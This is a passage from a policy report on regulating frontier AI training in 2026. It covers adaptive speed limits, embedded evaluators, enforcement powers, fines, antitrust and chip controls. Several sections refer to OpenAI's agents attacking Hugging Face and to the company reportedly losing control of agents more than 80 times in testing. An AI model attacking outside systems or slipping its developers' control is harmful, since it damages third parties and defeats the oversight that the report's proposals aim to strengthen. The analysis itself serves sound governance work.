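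The body should publish the list of abilities that trigger the emergency power, and the standard of proof, along with the schedule, when nobody knows which company's model will be the first to trigger it. If the standard is unclear, a company can argue for months about whether a test really showed the ability, and the 30 days make little difference. But if any alarming result counts, developers can't rely on the schedule.

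### Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit

Under all six rules, the schedule is a promise that somebody may later have to amend. A regulator could instead promise only a method for choosing the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show in *Technology Speed Limits* that such a rule has a strong theoretical advantage.

The model has a regulator and a company that is developing a technology. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn about it by scaling it up and by waiting. Each increase in scale is risky because the company can't reverse it, but waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how much more.

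An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose a technology has a 75 percent chance of being good. Each year it is used, a good technology is worth $10 billion and a bad one does $20 billion of harm. After one year of waiting, everybody will know which it is. If the company starts now, society gains an average of $2.5 billion a year, or $5 billion over two years. If the company waits a year and then starts only if the technology is good, society gains an average of $7.5 billion. But if the company keeps all the gains and bears only a fifth of the harm, it will start now, because it expects $13 billion from starting and $7.5 billion from waiting.

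A $7 billion tax on starting in the first year would make this company wait, because it would have only $6 billion left. The same tax would not delay a company that bears almost none of the harm, because that company expects about $15 billion and would keep $8 billion after tax. A first-year ban would stop both companies from starting that year. In the second year, the regulator would lift the ban if the technology had turned out to be good.

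That is a very simple adaptive speed limit. In general, an adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology, and the cap can rise from one period to the next by an amount that depends on what the regulator has learned. A company below the cap pays nothing and may go as slowly as it likes. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the cap at the scale the regulator would choose if it fully controlled the technology.

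Their first theorem is that no tax, quota or combination of the two gives society a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however little of the harm it bears. The worst case can't be better than the regulator's own choice, because the company might know nothing more than the regulator does. It also can't be worse. The company would stay below the cap only because it may learn something bad later and couldn't reverse the increase. Since the company cares less about harm than society does, society also gains whenever the company chooses to hold back.

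The second theorem, on time inconsistency, applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. The adaptive speed limit is then the only rule with this best worst case that the regulator has no reason to abandon later, because at every point, no other rule from then on would do at least as well in all cases and better in some. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that rules without the best worst case can do extremely badly, sometimes with unlimited losses, if the company learns in an unfavourable way.

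Several of the model's assumptions matter for AI. There is one company with no rivals, and the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and stop the company from exceeding the cap. The company must also be at least as willing to take risks as society is. If it bore all the harm but captured only a small part of the gains, it would go too slowly, and a cap wouldn't help. The theorem concerns the worst case, so another rule might do better on average if the regulator had a good idea of what the company knew.

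The model also leaves out the flood-plain problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for harms that become easier to prevent over time, but how fast this happens depends on the date and the scale, not on how much the company spends. A company in the model therefore gains nothing by being unprepared. A real company might, if it expects the regulator to choose whatever looks best at the time, as the government did when it waived the rule in the example with five companies.

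An adaptive limit also gives developers little certainty. Suppose that after a year, news that is only partly bad lowers the chance that the technology is good to 60 percent. Society would lose $2 billion a year on average if the company started, but the company would gain $4.4 billion. A regulator who had promised to lift the ban on that date would have to allow the loss or break the promise. Under the adaptive limit, the ban stays, and the company can't predict when it will end.

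Amodei also calls his waiting period a speed limit, but the theorem doesn't support any particular number of days. His rule restricts when a model may help with research, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap restricts the scale of the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they thought the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

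A schedule could revise its limit on model size or capability as results came in and still fix some safeguards years ahead. The regulator would publish which findings would lead it to raise the limit and which would lead it to hold the limit down. Weight security and restricted computing clusters would have firm dates, because companies are likely to need them whatever the limit. If a company missed such a date, the regulator could withhold increases from that company alone, which would harm the country far less than stopping the whole industry.

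## Inspection, legal powers and penalties

To enforce a schedule of safety requirements, somebody has to learn that a developer is planning a training run, check whether it meets the current requirements, settle any dispute about the result, stop the run if necessary, and punish violations. By the end of November 2026, leading companies had let outsiders begin some of the checking, and the European Union could impose large fines. But no authority in the United States or the EU had a clear legal power to block a frontier training run before it started.

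### Finding out about a run

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will reach 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan large runs carefully, so they usually know this before training ends and often before it starts. New York requires large developers to register, so the state knows who might train a frontier model but not when.

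Large runs are hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He also describes how an auditor could check a data centre's usage reports without seeing what its chips are computing. The auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an unreported run.

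Suppose a company has 500,000 registered chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them for training. An auditor who tests 100 chips at random has a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20,000. But the auditor can't test chips that the company never registered, so somebody also has to track chip sales.

Frontier AI developers are currently easy to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts their number at roughly five. It is much harder for outsiders to know what those companies are doing.

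### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators this access, and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

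In the past, outside testers mostly received a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model, and an evaluator can't check these by testing the model alone. If a schedule requires live monitoring during reinforcement learning, someone has to be able to look at the monitors while the model is training.

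Six employees of METR began working at Anthropic in October. They have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November, through agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in press reports, are noticeably stricter than METR's at Anthropic.

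| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Period | Since October 2026 | A four-month pilot |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Freely with employees OpenAI has approved, but OpenAI must know before any substantive talk with others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
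| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of its access |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thought only two of the four teams would be able to talk to any employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, says OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat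 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but says they don't meet Altman's pledge. He seems to be right, because assessors who can speak only to approved staff don't have the access of an ordinary employee.

Access at Anthropic has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he called the details commercially sensitive and said they might help other developers go faster. These are good reasons to keep the details from the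 public but not from a regulator, which could read the full version under a duty of secrecy.

### The comparison with banks

Anthropic and Amodei compare embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. Its three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

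More staff would help, and money may be available. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But there is no settled way to fund evaluators independently, and companies still choose who evaluates them, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

Bank examiners also work for the state and have legal authority. A bank can't refuse them entry, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. It can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise but has no power to enforce it.

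Legal authority isn't enough if nobody uses it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a similar worry that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A schedule could give findings more influence by specifying which ones automatically delay a training run.

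### Settling a dispute

Inspectors and developers will sometimes disagree about whether a step applies even when they look at the same evidence, as METR and Anthropic already have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

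Anthropic therefore both wrote the threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. A law would need to give that decision to someone else and set a rule for whether training can continue during a dispute. If it can, a run as long as GPT-4's could finish before a 90-day dispute is resolved. If the developer has to stop, a mistaken objection is expensive. Leaving 200,000 chips idle, at an assumed $2 an hour each, costs $9.6 million a day, or about $134 million over two weeks, although the developer could use some of the chips to serve customers. A reasonable compromise would be to stop the disputed work for at most 14 days while a standing panel hears the case.

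OpenAI's mid-2026 framework has the opposite default: a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline for evaluating it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the office could keep up. If five developers each released six models a year and each evaluation took one team six weeks, the office would need four teams to evaluate all 30. With two teams, it could finish only 17, and developers could release the other 13 without a completed evaluation.

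### Powers in force

The European Commission currently has stronger enforcement powers over frontier developers than any other Western authority. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Postponing the duties for high-risk uses didn't affect these powers. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has much more power over releases than over training runs.

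American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Developers may train several generations of models between audits, so the audits are better suited to checking a company's habits than to approving a particular run.

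States can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called the suit the first by a state over the attacks. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

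IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The state says OpenAI told it about more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing. If the court treated 80 of these as one violation each, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 in total. The sum could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer separately, but an order to change how OpenAI works would probably matter more. The judge would then have to decide what safe testing means without a published standard. The lawsuit also came four months after the attack, too late to stop a run.

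### The White House accord and the federal bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks the promise may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty. The promise is also loose enough that OpenAI could claim to be keeping it while giving assessors less access than Altman pledged.

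InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Axios reported that in June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. By November he also wanted it to have the same power over training when safeguards lag behind capability. This change matters for schedules because power over deployment alone leaves a developer free to train a dangerous model and use it internally.

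The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn was much more limited. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused technology firms of dictating acceptable body counts. These thresholds are much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The larger problem is that the bill required the danger to be imminent. A model that doesn't exist yet can hardly pose an imminent danger, so the government could rarely have used this power before a run, when the developer would lose least by stopping.

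Congress had not enacted any of these federal proposals by the end of November. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) describes AI legislation as largely stalled but expects that to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Legislators were still debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that President Trump could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. A federal power to stop training runs therefore looks unlikely soon unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident changes how Congress votes.

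### When a fine is enough

Suppose a developer can release a model early by skipping a required safety case. The model raises the developer's revenue by 10 percent, and half of the extra revenue is profit, so each month gained is worth 5 percent of a month's revenue. The maximum fine, 3 percent of a year's revenue, equals 36 percent of a month's revenue. Even a developer certain to be fined the maximum therefore profits if it releases the model more than 7.2 months early. The company's size doesn't matter, because the gain and the fine are both proportional to revenue.

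The table shows how many months a developer has to save before breaking the rule pays.

| Profit from each month gained, as a share of monthly revenue | Fine is certain | Even chance of a fine | Fine is certain, but revenue has tripled in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 1.8 months | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |

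The figures in the last column are lower because the Commission bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover. If a company's revenue triples in a year, 3 percent of last year's revenue is 1 percent of this year's. If revenue is steady and the developer has an even chance of being fined, the maximum fine would deter the developers in the first two rows, but not the third, from breaking a rule to save six weeks (about 1.4 months). It would deter only the developer in the first row from breaking a rule to save three months.

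American fines are far too small for this purpose. If a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue gains 5 percent of a month's revenue for each month it saves, it makes about $8 million per day saved. New York's maximum fine for a first violation would offset about three hours of that gain. The House draft's fine of $1 million per violation per day would offset an eighth of it, unless a regulator could count several violations at once.

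Fines therefore work best for duties that a developer gains little by ignoring, such as notifying a regulator or filing an incident report. They work badly when the developer expects the time it saves by ignoring a duty to decide who leads the market. They also can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay. In those cases the regulator needs the power to stop the training run.

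A stop order takes away the time a developer gains by starting a run unlawfully, as long as the regulator finds out soon enough. Suppose a developer would gain three months by starting without a safety case, and an inspector has an even chance of catching it before the model is in use. If the stop order delays the run by more than three months beyond the lawful date, the developer would lose time on average by making the attempt. If the inspector catches only one run in four, the delay has to be more than nine months. Frequent inspection raises the chance of detection, so shorter stops are enough, and these are also easier for a court to accept.

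### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree on limits without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law makes this risky. It bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to restrict output or hold back better products. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed not to train below a log-perplexity of 0.70, a customer could sue them for keeping better models off the market and claim three times its losses. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

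A safety purpose may not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An AI agreement would differ somewhat, since it would limit dangerous products rather than prices, but company lawyers would still have reason to worry.

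Agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny for good reason. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. An agreement among AI companies on a common pace of safety work could likewise protect the slowest company from competition.

Developers have several options that carry less antitrust risk. They can lobby together for a law, and each can follow it once it exists. They can probably agree on how to measure perplexity or monitorability, because a shared test leaves each company free to decide what to build. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, but its answer doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. A presidential accord doesn't give them immunity either. The legally secure way to agree on when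 everyone must stop is for Congress to set the limit or to exempt the agreement under public supervision.

### Developers in other countries

A national schedule can apply to foreign developers that sell in the country. The EU's rules, for example, cover any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so a Chinese or American developer that wants European revenue has a reason to comply. A developer that uses its model only in its own country has much less reason to. A recall also achieves little once a developer has published a model's weights and people have copied them.

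Controls on chip sales could also help enforce inspection. Belfield proposes that only countries with an internationally certified system for regulating frontier AI be allowed to import the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas the items controlled by nuclear suppliers each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country could set a similar condition for companies within its borders, so that a developer that refused inspection couldn't buy enough chips for a frontier run.

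InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and do more to stop companies from copying models by training on the models' answers. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These measures might preserve the American lead, giving American companies time to meet stricter requirements. But unlike Belfield's plan, they don't give China a reason to accept inspections, because accepting them wouldn't restore its access to chips. A government that wants Chinese developers to join a common schedule would have to offer them something in return, most obviously access to chips.
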